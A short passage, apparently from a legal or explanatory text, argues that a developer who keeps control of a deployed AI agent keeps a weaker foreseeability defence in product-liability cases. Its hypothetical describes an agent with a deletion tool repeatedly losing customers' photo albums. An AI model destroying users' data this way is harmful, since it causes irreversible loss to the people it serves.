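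The objection also weakens over time if the developer keeps control of its product, because courts must then judge the product's safety as of when it left the developer's control, rather than when it was sold. Suppose the developer released its agent in January and the photo company connected the deletion tool in March. By October, other customers have reported several lost albums, and the developer is still running the agent on its own servers. Even if the developer could not have foreseen the problem in January, that would be a weak defence if another album disappeared in November.
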